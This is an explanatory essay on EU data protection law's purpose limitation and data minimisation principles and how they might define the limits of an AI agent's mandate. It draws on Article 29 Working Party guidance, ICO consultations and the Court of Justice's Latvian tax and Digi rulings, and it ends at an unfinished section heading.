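# Purpose limitation in data protection law as a model for what an AI agent's goal permits

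## What purpose limitation is and why it might bound an AI agent

Purpose limitation is a principle of data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people. An organisation that collects personal data must state its purpose for collecting them, and may not later use them in a way incompatible with that purpose. A companion principle, data minimisation, restricts the organisation to the data that the purpose needs. European authorities and courts have worked with versions of these principles since the 1970s, and much of that work has been deciding how much a short statement of purpose allows.

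AI agents, systems that use a language model to pursue a goal by taking steps with software tools, raise a similar question. Suppose an employee tells an agent to "book my trip to the Lisbon conference in March", and the agent can read the employee's mailbox and calendar, browse the web and pay with a company card. The agent may surely look up the dates and buy a plane ticket. It is less clear whether it may search ten years of email for a passport number, tell the hotel about a medical condition mentioned in a message to a doctor, or cancel a meeting that clashes with the flight. Each of these could help with the trip, but the employee mentioned none of them. One way to decide is to judge each action by the tests that data protection law applies to each new use of data, namely whether it fits the stated purpose and whether it is necessary for that purpose.

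### The legal rule and its institutions

The current European wording is in Article 5 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data. Article 5(1)(b) requires personal data to be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and "not further processed in a ...". The duty to state the purpose clearly, no later than the moment of collection, is called purpose specification. Further processing means anything an organisation does with the data after collecting them. The rule allows new uses that are compatible with the original purpose, and Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether they are. Archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics are not considered incompatible, subject to safeguards.

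Article 5(1)(c) sets out the principle of data minimisation, which requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Under Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require, with an exception for archives, research and statistics. Both provisions depend on a stated purpose, because nobody can judge whether a phone number is necessary without knowing what it will be used for. The Article 29 Working Party, in *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), treated purpose specification as a prerequisite for the rules on relevance, accuracy and retention.

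In data protection law, the controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and the data subject is the person the data are about. For example, a hospital is the controller of its patient files, and the patients are the data subjects. Under Article 5(2), the controller must obey the principles and be able to demonstrate that it does.

Several bodies interpret these provisions, and their views carry different weight. Each EU country has an independent data protection authority, which handles complaints, investigates controllers, and can fine them or order them to stop processing data. The Article 29 Working Party was an independent advisory body created by Article 29 of a 1995 directive, and its opinions were not binding. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, replaced it in 2018. The Board issues guidelines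 and can also settle disputes between authorities with binding decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg has the final say on what the GDPR means, and it answers questions that national courts refer to it.

### How the rule developed

In 1968 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, asked whether existing law protected privacy against modern technology. A study found that it did not, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981). The concern was that computers used in administration could store far more than paper files and do many more things with the contents. The organisation's ministers responded with two sets of recommendations to governments. The Council of Europe's *Resolution (73) 22* (1973), on private data banks, said that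 information should be relevant to the purpose for which a company stored it, and that without "appropriate authorisation" the company should not use it for any other purpose or pass it to third parties. This was stricter than today's rule because it made no exception for a new purpose close to the original one. *Resolution (74) 29* (1974) covered the public sector and added that, especially for intimate or potentially discriminatory information, a law or public document must state the purpose clearly. It allowed use for other purposes only if the law expressly permitted it, a competent authority approved it, or the rules of the data bank were amended.

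Two instruments drafted in parallel introduced the idea of compatibility. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that cooperate on economic matters, adopted its *Guidelines governing the protection of privacy and transborder flows of personal data* (1980). Under the guidelines, an organisation should state its purpose no later than when it collects the data. It could later use the data for other purposes that were "not incompatible" with the first, provided it specified the new purpose at each change. Any other use needed the data subject's consent or the authority of law. The Council of Europe then opened for signature *ETS 108* (1981), a treaty usually called Convention 108, which turned the earlier recommendations into obligations for the states that joined and also banned incompatible use. The Council of Europe explained that the wording rules out storing data for undefined purposes,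 but it left each country to decide how controllers should specify a purpose. Individuals could not derive rights from the treaty without a national law.

By the 1990s, differences between those national laws were obstructing data transfers within the EU, even between countries that had ratified the Convention, according to CORDIS's *Council adopts directive on protection of personal data*. The EU adopted the Data Protection Directive in 1995 to bring the national laws closer together. The Directive kept the ban on incompatible use, added the requirement that a purpose be explicit, and provided that historical, statistical and scientific reuse was not incompatible if member states supplied safeguards. But each country still had to write its own statute, and practice continued to diverge. According to a study cited by the Article 29 Working Party, the test for incompatibility in some Belgian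 cases was what the data subject could reasonably expect. Germany and the Netherlands used balancing tests, while the United Kingdom and Greece tied the question to fairness, lawfulness and transparency.

The GDPR replaced the Directive with a single text that has applied directly in every member state since May 2018. The European Commission's 2012 draft would have let a controller, for most kinds of processing, use data for an incompatible purpose if it could find a new legal ground. The Working Party objected that this would erode purpose limitation, and asked legislators to write a list of compatibility factors into the law instead. The final text includes such a list and a duty to demonstrate compliance. It also uses the phrase "limited to what is necessary" where Convention 108 had "not excessive". The sentence on purpose limitation itself changed very little.

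Legislators are revising the GDPR again through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. An earlier note from the chair of the member states' talks, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), listed one change that bears on purpose limitation: further processing for scientific research would count as compatible without any additional requirement. The chair also argued in the note that simplification should not substantively revise the GDPR's core principles. Since leaving the EU, the United Kingdom has had its own amended version of the GDPR, the *United Kingdom General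 Data Protection Regulation* (2016), in which the ban on incompatible processing expressly covers processing "by or on behalf of a controller".

### Agents, tool calls and mandates

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a business trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks exchange rates, transport routes, the weather and the news, makes the purchases and sends the employee the plan. In a flexible agent like this, the language model divides the goal into smaller tasks and chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, so nobody writes out the sequence beforehand.

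A tool call is one such action through software. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it produces a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a mailbox search for "passport". Ordinary software around the model reads this request, runs the search with the account's credentials and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. A payment works the same way, except that the details are an amount and a recipient. Another program or a person can inspect the request and refuse it before the software carries it out.

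The principal is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and for whom it acts. Other people also shape the agent's behaviour. The AEPD names the developers who build the system, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user, who sets the objectives and decides which tools the agent may use. In the Lisbon example, the employee gives the task but the company owns the card and the mailbox, so it may be unclear whose wishes count when the two differ. Anyone else affected by an action, such as the hotel or the colleagues whose messages are in the mailbox, is a third party.

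The mandate is the set of actions that the task permits. It is usually much smaller than the agent's access. Someone who lends a colleague an office key to fetch a folder has not given permission to read the diary on the desk, even though the key makes it possible. Similarly, an agent booking a trip may have credentials that open every message in a mailbox, when the task requires only a few. Anyone can look up the agent's access in the account settings, but working out its mandate requires interpreting the instruction it was given, and the legal tests might help with that.

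### What would correspond to what

Under purpose limitation, an organisation that holds data with many possible uses has briefly stated its purpose and must decide about uses the statement does not mention. The Article 29 Working Party described the principle as a way to reconcile predictability with a practical need for flexibility, and as a check on "mission creep", the gradual spread of data use beyond the original reason for collection. Similarly, a person who delegates work to an AI agent wants it to do nothing surprising, but also not to ask permission at every step. The proposal matches the elements of the two cases as follows.

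| Data protection law | AI agent | Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Granted access | Mailbox, calendar, web browser, company card |
| Stated purpose | Task | "Book my trip to the Lisbon conference in March" |
| Further use | Next action | Searching old email for a passport number |
| Data subject | Principal or third party | The employee, or a colleague whose messages the agent reads |

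The match is imperfect in three ways. First, data protection law governs uses of personal data, not actions in general. When an agent reads a colleague's messages for a company or sends a passport number to an airline, the GDPR can apply directly. The analogy is needed when the agent buys a non-refundable ticket, deletes a file or changes a setting. Some legal ideas extend easily to such actions. For example, a limit on how long a controller keeps data suggests a limit on how long an agent keeps its access. Other ideas need a substitute, such as the sensitivity of the data, which matters a good deal in law. For a purchase, its cost and whether anyone can reverse it probably matter more.

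Purpose limitation also protects a different person than a limit on an agent does. A controller writes the purpose and is then bound by it for the benefit of the data subject, who often had no say in the wording. With an agent, the principal writes the task, and the limit binds the agent, largely for the principal's own benefit. Authorities have reason to distrust a controller's broad wording because it gives the controller more freedom, whereas a principal who gives a vague instruction has usually just been brief. The principal can also widen the task at any time by saying so, while a controller cannot make an incompatible use lawful merely by announcing a new purpose. Third parties, such as the colleagues whose messages are in the mailbox, are closer to the data subject's position, because they did not write the instruction and the employee cannot waive their interests.

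Finally, authorities mostly enforce purpose limitation after the data has been used. Controllers must settle their purposes before they start, and for high-risk processing they must also carry out a formal impact assessment, but no official approves each use of the data. An authority typically steps in after a complaint or a leak, and then examines each case at some length. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in an hour, and some of them, such as sending an email, are hard or impossible to undo. A limit on its mandate would therefore have to be checked before each call goes through, even for an open-ended task, where the purpose gives the checker much less guidance.

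## How precisely a purpose must be stated

Purpose limitation restricts very little when the purpose is vague. A company that collects phone numbers "for business purposes" can defend almost any later use of them, much as an agent told to "help with my work" could defend almost any tool call. The GDPR requires purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate", but it does not define a purpose or set how much detail a controller must give. Much of the official guidance comes from the Article 29 Working Party, whose 2013 opinion interpreted the same three words in the 1995 Directive.

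### Specified purposes

A purpose is specified when the controller has worked out what it will use the data for. The controller must document this assessment and be able to prove that it made one. The stated purpose must be detailed enough to "determine what kind of processing is and is not ...", and to let someone assess whether the processing is lawful and choose safeguards. *Purpose definition as a crucial step for determining the legal basis* (Becker, Chokoshvili and colleagues, 2024) reports that the European Data Protection Board repeated this standard in its guidelines on online services, so the standard remained in use after the Directive was replaced.

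The Working Party gave four examples of purposes that are usually too vague unless the controller adds detail: "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research". Such phrases rule out little. An online shop that wants to improve its users' experience might fix a slow checkout page, or it might estimate each customer's income and rearrange the products accordingly. Both arguably improve the experience, so the phrase does not distinguish between them. Similarly, "IT security" could cover a log of failed passwords or a program that reads employees' messages, and "future research" does not specify a subject.

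Becker and colleagues found the existing guidance too abstract to apply, so they tried to turn the standard into a procedure for medical researchers. They derived two main requirements from the GDPR's other provisions. First, the purpose must be specific enough to inform the design of the processing, so that the controller can explain why it needs these people's data and these types of data. Second, the purpose must have an end point, or at least criteria for deciding whether the controller has achieved it, because otherwise nobody could work out how long to keep the data. They note that the French version of the GDPR uses the word *finalité*, which suggests both an aim and a finish.

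"Cancer research" is not precise enough as a purpose because it has no end point. "Finding new therapies in oncology" describes a result, but it is still not precise enough because it does not indicate which patients or records the project needs. Determining a suitable biomarker (a measurable sign in the body) for predicting how a particular disease will progress is precise enough. The researchers do not have to know in advance which type of data will contain the biomarker. Before they start, they must decide what they will examine and tell the data subjects, but the stated purpose can leave this out because it concerns the means. In practice, Becker and colleagues expect many statements to include some of the "how", because the result alone often does not explain why the controller needs the data.

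Becker and colleagues infer the need for an end point from the rules on how long a controller may process data, and it does not suit every project. Some studies follow a large group of people for decades, and the research questions only emerge as participants fall ill. Recital 33, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, states that researchers cannot always specify the full purpose when they collect the data. Becker and colleagues suggest that researchers in such studies should state the range of questions they will pursue, explain how they will choose among them, and tell participants as each question becomes definite.

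### When a short statement is enough

How much detail a stated purpose needs depends on the context. The Working Party described a small boutique whose only direct marketing is a printed catalogue posted once a year to 200 customers. It is enough for the boutique to tell them when they sign up that it will use their details only for the catalogue, will not share them, and will take anyone off the list on request. A large online retailer that analyses its customers' behaviour to target advertisements is also doing marketing, but it must explain how it processes the data and disclose the criteria it uses to profile people.

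When custom makes a purpose obvious, the controller hardly needs to state it, but it must spell out any further purpose. A customer who hires a local trader to install a heating system and service it every year gives the trader a name, address and telephone number, and both know what these are for. If the trader also wants to send advertisements for other services, it must disclose this specifically. Similarly, a job applicant expects the employer to read a CV to fill the current vacancy, but the employer must say so if it also plans to use the CV for later recruitment or promotions.

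More detail can also make a statement worse. The Working Party warned that long, legalistic descriptions may contain disclaimers instead of useful information. Its example was a bank whose general terms list several purposes: providing the financial services that clients request, telling them about other services, preventing fraud, and reporting to public authorities. The Working Party thought the first was clear enough for most clients, although the bank would need a more precise version for internal use. It thought the others were too general to be a useful specification, and doubted that listing them gave the bank any more freedom to use the data. A layered notice, which gives the key information in a few words and links to a fuller description, often works better.

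### Overall purposes and their parts

A controller can divide most purposes into smaller ones. For example, to process a claim for a social benefit, an agency verifies the claimant's identity, checks eligibility and consults other agencies' records. The Working Party allowed controllers to group related operations like these under one overall purpose, which is useful for the first layer of a notice. But a controller should not use one broad purpose to justify activities only remotely related to it. Each separate purpose still needs enough detail for an authority to judge whether collecting the data for it is lawful, and data relevant to one purpose may be irrelevant to another.

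Population registers show how a very broad overall purpose can work. The laws that govern them often permit use of the information "for any public task", which would exclude almost nothing on its own. Most of the limits come from detailed provisions in the same laws on who may access the data, in what situations and for what purposes.

The opposite mistake is to divide a purpose too finely. Becker and colleagues give the example of building a research database. This is a clear and achievable goal, but it does not justify collecting medical records, because a database is only worth having for the studies that will use it. They recommend asking which result would be enough by itself to justify collecting the data. Steps necessary for that result belong to the same purpose, but the controller must specify a separate purpose for any step it could leave out and still reach the result.

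### Explicit and legitimate purposes

A purpose is explicit if the controller has expressed it clearly rather than kept it hidden. The Working Party said that the controller's staff, its contractors, the authorities and the data subjects should all understand the statement in the same way. The wording therefore depends on the audience. For example, a gaming site for teenagers or an agency that handles asylum applications must take its readers' age, language and culture into account. The Directive's translations differed slightly. The German *eindeutig* means "unambiguous" and concerns the result, whereas the English "explicit" and the Dutch *uitdrukkelijk omschreven* concern the act of expressing the purpose. In the Working Party's view, all the versions required the controller to communicate enough for everyone to reach the same understanding.

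The requirement to make a purpose explicit is separate from the duty to inform data subjects. A controller can state its purpose explicitly in a privacy notice, in a notification to an authority, or in information for its own data protection officer. The purpose does not always have to be written down, but a written record proves what it originally was if someone later compares it with what the controller did.

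Whether a purpose is "legitimate" depends on its content, not on how clearly the controller states it. Every purpose needs at least one of the legal grounds for processing data listed in the GDPR, such as consent. The Working Party argued that a legitimate purpose must also comply with the rest of the law, including employment, contract, consumer and anti-discrimination law. Its example was a business that used the surnames of loyalty card holders to guess their ethnicity and sent some groups better discounts than others. Describing the scheme accurately would have made its purpose explicit but not legitimate. Legitimacy can also depend on customs and codes of ethics, and it can change as technology and social attitudes change.

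### When the statement is missing or false

The same business told its customers only that "loyalty card data may be used for marketing purposes". According to the Working Party, authorities do not have to accept a controller's own description of its purpose. If they did, a vague or misleading notice would be an advantage. A controller that fails to state its purpose, or states it inaccurately, may not use the data for whatever it likes or decide the purpose by its own interpretation of inconsistent documents. A misleading or unfair notice cannot legitimise a use, even if lawyers drafted it carefully.

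An authority must reconstruct the purpose, using the published statement as the main evidence. When that statement is inconsistent or does not match reality, the authority must consider all the facts, together with the data subjects' common understanding and reasonable expectations, meaning what a reasonable person in their position would expect the controller to do with the data.

People's expectations are important when an authority reconstructs a purpose that was badly stated. Suppose a shop asks for addresses to deliver parcels but has planned from the start to sell them to advertisers. If the authority looked only at the shop's conduct, it might conclude that selling addresses was one of the original purposes and that the sale complied with it. Considering expectations prevents this, because customers who gave an address for a delivery would not expect the shop to sell it. The facts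 also matter because the Working Party wanted authorities to measure necessity and relevance against the actual purpose, and a controller's conduct is often better evidence of that purpose than its notice. The opinion does not explain how to weigh expectations against the facts when they conflict. Whatever purpose it reconstructs, an authority can also punish the defective statement as a breach in itself.

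### The Latvian tax case

In *Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (C-175/20), decided on 24 February 2022, the Court of Justice dealt with a demand for data by Latvia's tax authority, after which the case is named. The other party was a company that ran a website where people advertised used cars. The tax authority had previously had access to the sellers' data, but the company removed that access, according to Barbey (2022) in *L'application du RGPD aux autorités fiscales*.

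On 28 August 2018 the authority asked the company to restore its access to the vehicle identification numbers on the site. These 17-character codes count as personal data because they can be linked to a car's successive owners. As Horten's *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls* recounts, the authority also demanded information about every advertisement in the "Passenger cars" section from 14 July to 31 August. For each one it wanted the link, the text, the make and model, the identification number, the price and the seller's telephone number, in a format it could filter. It gave the company until 3 September. If the company could not restore access, it was to explain why and send the previous month's advertisements by the third day of every month, with no end date.

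A Latvian tax law obliged providers of online advertising to supply information about their advertisers on request. One provider refused such a request, arguing that it breached proportionality and purpose limitation. The company complained to the tax authority's management and then went to court, and lost both times. The appeal court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Mikiver and Siitam (2024) stress in *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR* that the authority was not investigating any particular offence. It wanted a large set of data to find out which advertisers might be breaking the law.

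The Court first held that the GDPR applied. A separate directive covers police and prosecutors when they process data to deal with crime, but it does not cover a tax administration just because some of its data might later be useful in a prosecution. Latvia could, under strict conditions, have passed a law restricting the data protection principles for tax purposes, but it had not done so. The general power to request information did not amount to such a law.

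The authority's aim was tax control, but its request did not state any purpose, as Barbey points out. The Court accepted that collecting taxes and fighting fraud are tasks in the public interest and can provide a legal ground for the demand. But an authority must also state the specific purposes of its request, so that the company and the courts can check whether it is lawful, according to *Information requested by the tax authorities?* (2022) by the Belgian law firm Eubelius. The authority's general task gives it the power to ask for data, but the specific purpose is needed to decide how much it may ask for. Eubelius also warned companies that they risk breaching the GDPR themselves if they hand data to tax authorities without examining the request.

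The Court's other main holding was that the authority may not collect personal data in a general and undifferentiated way, and must leave out anything not strictly necessary for its purposes. The period covered must also be no longer than strictly necessary. Barbey explains that an open-ended request does not automatically breach this rule, but the authority must prove that it needs the period it has chosen. The Court left the Latvian court to decide whether this demand went too far. Wahl (2022), in *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*, considers the ruling relevant to requests by public authorities in general.

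The two holdings depend on each other. If the stated purpose were to check whether one dealer had declared all its sales, the authority would need only that dealer's advertisements. If the purpose is to find anyone who might be evading tax, almost every advertisement on the site is relevant, and the ban on undifferentiated collection becomes the main limit on what the authority can collect. Mikiver and Siitam note that the Court did not examine in depth how the authority planned to analyse the data, though doing so would have helped to show which data it needed.

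### A fine for vague purposes

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google 50 million euros in January 2019, partly because of how the company described its purposes to people setting up an Android phone. The CNIL found the descriptions too generic and vague for users to understand how extensive the processing was. Google had also spread the information over several documents, and some of it took five or six clicks to reach. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020.

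The CNIL based the fine on breaches of the duty to inform people and of the rules on consent, not on purpose limitation. Google had asked users to agree to all of its purposes together, and they could not know what they were accepting. Becker and colleagues explain that consent always relates to a purpose, so if the controller has not specified the purpose properly, the consent is invalid and any processing that relies on it is unlawful. An authority can therefore punish a controller for a vague purpose without deciding how precise it should have been.

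### Can training a model be a purpose?

The developer of a language model trains it on large amounts of text, some of which contains personal data, and may not know what users will do with the model. It is unclear whether people can learn enough about the use of their data from a stated purpose such as "training a machine-learning model" or "developing a general-purpose model".

In February 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection authority, wrote in its *Generative AI second call for evidence* that developers who rely on a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" would probably have difficulty explaining which processing it covers. They would also find it hard to show why they need particular types of personal data. The ICO accepted that a purpose is harder to define in the early stages, because many developers want a model that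 can do almost anything. It still expected them to consider what kinds of products the model could lead to and what functions it would have.

The ICO also treated developing a model and developing an application based on it as different purposes, even when one organisation does both. Collecting data from the web can be another separate purpose. The same model might answer customers' emails for one company and draft contracts for another, and the data needed to adapt it for emails may be useless for contracts. An application's purpose is usually much easier to specify than a model's.

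The ICO's *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle* reported in December 2024 that the 46 organisations that responded disagreed about how precisely a developer can or should state its purpose while developing a model. AI developers and some law firms argued that it is difficult to be explicit at that stage because a model's uses are open-ended. Many civil society groups and creative businesses thought that "developing a model" was too broad a purpose unless the developer also made the uses clearer. Some civil society groups said that no developer could define a specific purpose during development. Financial companies worried instead that fixing a purpose during development would restrict what they could later do with the model.

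Respondents agreed more about fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular job), which most thought was more likely to have a sufficiently specific purpose. Technology trade bodies objected to rigidly separating development from use, because in practice developers go back and forth between them. The ICO kept its position. All sides had asked for examples of an acceptable purpose for training a generative model, but the ICO said only that it would consider adding some to its next guidance.

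Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, reach a similar view from the wording of the law. Data subjects must be able to foresee the nature and extent of the processing, so Funta and Kohlenz doubt that a reference to model training or "algorithmic optimisation" is enough by itself, even though technical writers often treat machine learning as a neutral method. Funta and Kohlenz write about retailers, which usually hold customer data collected for another purpose, such as an address for a delivery. In their analysis, training a model, validating it and applying it to customers are legally distinct stages, and each may involve a change of purpose.

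The research database in Becker and colleagues suggests a different way to divide the process. Finishing a model is a clear end point, but a model, like a database, has little value apart from its uses. If a hospital trains a model solely to draft discharge letters, the training looks like a necessary step towards the letters, not a separate purpose. The ICO would still require two purposes, one for the model and one for the application. On either approach, the hospital can explain why it needs old discharge letters but not its staff's payroll records.

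The developer of a general-purpose model cannot give that kind of explanation as easily. It could name the model's main functions, the kinds of products it expects the model to be used in and some uses it rules out, which would be more precise than "developing a model". But nearly any text might make such a model slightly better, so even an honest and detailed statement may not give anyone a reason to leave out a particular person's data.

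## When a new use is compatible with the original purpose

Controllers often find a second use for data they already hold. A bookshop with thousands of delivery addresses might want to count its customers in each town before it opens another branch. The GDPR does not require this second use to have the same purpose as the first. It forbids only incompatible uses, and the Article 29 Working Party took this double negative as a sign that legislators wanted to leave controllers some flexibility. That flexibility helps when neither the controller nor the data subject thought of a useful application at first, or when people's expectations change.

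The Working Party insisted that a new legal ground, such as consent or a contract, could not by itself make an incompatible use lawful. Under recital 50 of the GDPR, a compatible use is easier to justify because the controller can rely on the legal ground that allowed it to collect the data.

### Formal and substantive assessment

A controller or authority can compare an old purpose with a new one in two ways. In a formal assessment, they check whether the written statement of purpose covers the new use, explicitly or by implication. In a substantive assessment, they also consider how people understand, or should understand, both purposes in context.

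The Working Party chose the substantive assessment. Comparing texts can be too rigid, even though it looks more objective. It also encourages controllers to write their purposes in increasingly legalistic language to leave room for later uses. A substantive assessment avoids this incentive and adapts better as society changes. But somebody has to judge when a different purpose becomes an incompatible one, and careful people may disagree.

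Many uses need little or no analysis. The Working Party gave the example of an online retailer that uses a customer's address and bank details every week to deliver a box of organic vegetables and take payment. This is obviously compatible because it is the customary way to achieve the stated purpose, even if the retailer did not spell out every detail at the start.

Suppose the retailer wants to use the customer's email address and purchase history to send personalised offers, including offers for its organic dairy products. It also wants to give the customer's name, contact details and purchase history to a business contact who has opened an organic butcher's shop nearby. Neither use is obviously compatible, so the retailer must analyse both. It may reach different answers because only the second use sends the data to another company. The further a new use is from the original purpose,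 the more thorough the analysis must be. The retailer may also need extra safeguards, such as telling customers about the change and giving them a clear choice.

In a third variant, the retailer secretly installs software that detects whether a customer uses an Apple computer or a Windows PC, and gives Windows users bigger discounts. A reasonable customer would find this unexpected and objectionable. Such a use is very likely incompatible, and further analysis is worthwhile only in marginal cases.

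### The five factors

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for the cases that need analysis. They closely follow the four that the Working Party recommended in 2013, except that the GDPR treats the nature of the data and the consequences of the new use as separate factors. The list is not exhaustive, and the factors have no fixed weights.

The Working Party wanted authorities to judge the link between the purposes on its substance, since the controller may have written very little about its original purpose. The link is strong if the original purpose already implied the new use, or if the new use is a logical next step. For example, a government department that obtains security clearances for its staff may keep the certificates so that auditors can check that it obtained them. The link is missing when a bus company tests its drivers for alcohol before each shift and then uses the recorded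 times to find out who arrived late, because checking sobriety and checking punctuality are unrelated purposes.

**The context of collection** includes the relationship between the controller and the data subjects, and what they could reasonably expect. The more customary and expected a use is in that relationship, the more likely it is to be compatible. Some relationships create an expectation of strict confidentiality. In one of the Working Party's examples, a doctor gives his wife's travel agency the details of patients who have just left hospital, so that it can offer them "Get Well Quick" holidays. The patients could assume that the doctor had collected this information only to treat them.

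The context also includes the balance of power. The bus drivers were legally required to take the alcohol test, so they could not have kept the record from their employer. The Working Party wanted a stricter assessment where people had little choice about supplying their data, or where they had consented to vague terms. A law that already describes the later use counts towards compatibility, because it makes the use predictable.

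**The nature of the data.** Article 6(4) names criminal convictions and the special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin and political opinions. The Working Party would also take particular care with location data, communications, and data about children or other vulnerable people. More sensitive data has a narrower range of compatible uses, though it can still have some. Ordinary data can also support sensitive conclusions. One can of beer on a receipt reveals very little, but a supermarket that searches its loyalty card records for heavy drinkers to send them health advice has inferred something about their health.

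The **consequences for data subjects** can count for or against the new use. When a car manufacturer asks the public vehicle register for owners' addresses so that it can recall cars with a dangerous fault, the owners benefit. Negative consequences include discrimination, decisions by third parties, and the distress of losing control over personal information. Uncertainty also counts against a use, for example when a controller publishes data or passes them to someone who will use them in an unknown way. The Working Party also considered whether a controller could achieve its aim in a less harmful way, as the supermarket could have done by putting the same leaflets near the tills.

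The GDPR gives encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as examples of safeguards. A controller can also combine individual records into totals, prevent staff from using the data to make decisions about particular people, or let data subjects object. The Working Party thought good safeguards could compensate for weakness elsewhere, including a change of purpose or a purpose the controller had not specified clearly enough. The controller must first specify the new purpose, though doing so is not always enough. Safeguards are the easiest factor for a controller to improve, since it can no longer change the circumstances in which it collected the data.

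The Working Party warned against applying the factors mechanically, because one consideration can outweigh several others. In one example, a school gives a non-profit organisation the contact details of pupils aged 8 to 13 and their parents, and the organisation invites them to a workshop on internet safety. The workshop's aims are close to the school's own, and it would probably benefit the children. But the school itself could have told the families about the workshop. Despite the similar aims and likely benefit, the unnecessary transfer to a third party suggested that the use was incompatible.

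### Holiday photographs and loyalty cards

The Working Party based many of its examples on real cases from national authorities, sometimes with altered facts. It meant them to illustrate its reasoning, not to serve as final rulings, since an extra safeguard might change the result. In two pairs of examples, similar uses lead to different answers.

The first pair is about photographs. The manager of a small trekking company photographed eight customers on a mountain holiday and shared the pictures on a password-protected site, on the understanding that they were for personal use only. Two years later, the manager wanted to use some of them to advertise on the company's website. The pictures were inoffensive but fairly intimate. At a reunion, the manager asked the people in them for permission, had those who agreed sign a short document, and used only their photographs. The purpose had changed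 significantly, but the Working Party considered the new use compatible because the company had informed people properly and obtained their free consent.

In the other example, a large photo-sharing site had promised its users that it would share their pictures only "with whom you want, when you want". Two years later, it emailed them a new privacy policy, which treated anyone who did not remove their photographs within 30 days as having agreed to let the site use them for any purpose, including advertising. Users also had to click "I accept" before they could continue browsing, so the site could claim consent as well. But it had broken a specific promise, the new purpose had no limits, and users who had uploaded two years of photographs had few suitable alternatives. The Working Party thought that consent obtained in this way was unlikely to compensate for the change.

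The second pair is about customer profiling. A department store used software to predict from loyalty card purchases which customers were pregnant and by how many months, and sent them matching offers. A father complained after advertisements for pregnancy products revealed to him that his teenage daughter was pregnant. A chain of gardening shops also analysed its customers' purchases, and offered one of them a discount on a lawnmower just as her old one was starting to fail. The chain had explained its profiling in plain language, let customers choose general discounts without profiling, and published the criteria it used to set the discounts.

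The Working Party found a strong indication of incompatibility in the first case and thought the second much less problematic. A formal assessment could easily have missed the difference, because the department store's terms said it might use loyalty card data for marketing, including special offers and discount coupons, and the pregnancy offers fit that description. The problem was that the store had secretly inferred something many customers would want to keep private. A company that has to disclose how its profiling works is less likely to choose a method its customers would find objectionable.

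### The Digi test database

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on both compatibility and storage in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (C-77/21, 2022). The dispute between Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers, and the Hungarian data protection authority arose from a forgotten copy of a database.

In April 2018, a technical failure affected one of Digi's servers. Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a new test database. It ran its tests and fixed the fault, but did not delete the copy. On 23 September 2019, an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security flaws in order to report them, told Digi that its data on about 322,000 people were accessible, and sent a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the flaw, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the database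 and notified the authority two days later.

The authority found that Digi had kept a large amount of identifiable data for nearly 18 months without any purpose. In May 2020 it fined the company 100 million forints, about 248,000 euros, and ordered it to review all its databases. Digi challenged the decision in the Budapest High Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether purpose limitation and the rule on storage allowed a company to keep such a copy.

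The Court of Justice held that copying data into a new database is further processing. But compatibility matters only if the new purpose differs from the original one. Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts. It argued that the copy had the same purpose, since it guaranteed access to subscribers' data until the errors were corrected. The authority argued that testing and correcting errors was a separate purpose. The Court told the Hungarian judges to treat testing and error correction as the purpose of the copy, and to assess whether that purpose was compatible with performing the contracts.

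According to the Court, the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the further processing, and ensure that the new use does not depart from customers' legitimate expectations. Testing satisfied both requirements. Errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service that customers had signed up for, and customers would expect their provider to correct them. Nothing in the Hungarian court's account suggested that the data were sensitive, that the testing itself had harmed anyone, or that Digi lacked appropriate safeguards. The Court left the Hungarian judges to verify this. The safeguards probably deserved close scrutiny because a hacker had gained access to the data.

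The phrase about a close link may be stricter than the GDPR, which lists "any link" as one of several factors to consider. Read literally, the phrase makes a close link a condition of compatibility, so even excellent safeguards could not make up for the lack of one. The Court did not say whether it meant this, and it did not have to, because the link between testing and the contracts was clear.

Digi was allowed to make the copy but not to keep it indefinitely. The Court explained that the principles in Article 5 apply cumulatively, so a compatible use must also comply with the limit on storage. The Hungarian court had wondered whether that limit depended on the time needed to perform the subscription contracts or to correct the errors. The Court decided that a company may keep a test database only as long as it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi said it had failed to delete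 the copy through an oversight, but the Court considered this irrelevant.

Data kept for a new purpose therefore has its own time limit, even when that purpose is compatible with the original one. Digi could keep a subscriber's details in its main database for as long as the contract required, but it had to delete the test copy once the tests were over. The court did not consider whether Digi could have run its tests with invented customer records, which is a question of data minimisation.

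### Consent and laws that allow a new purpose

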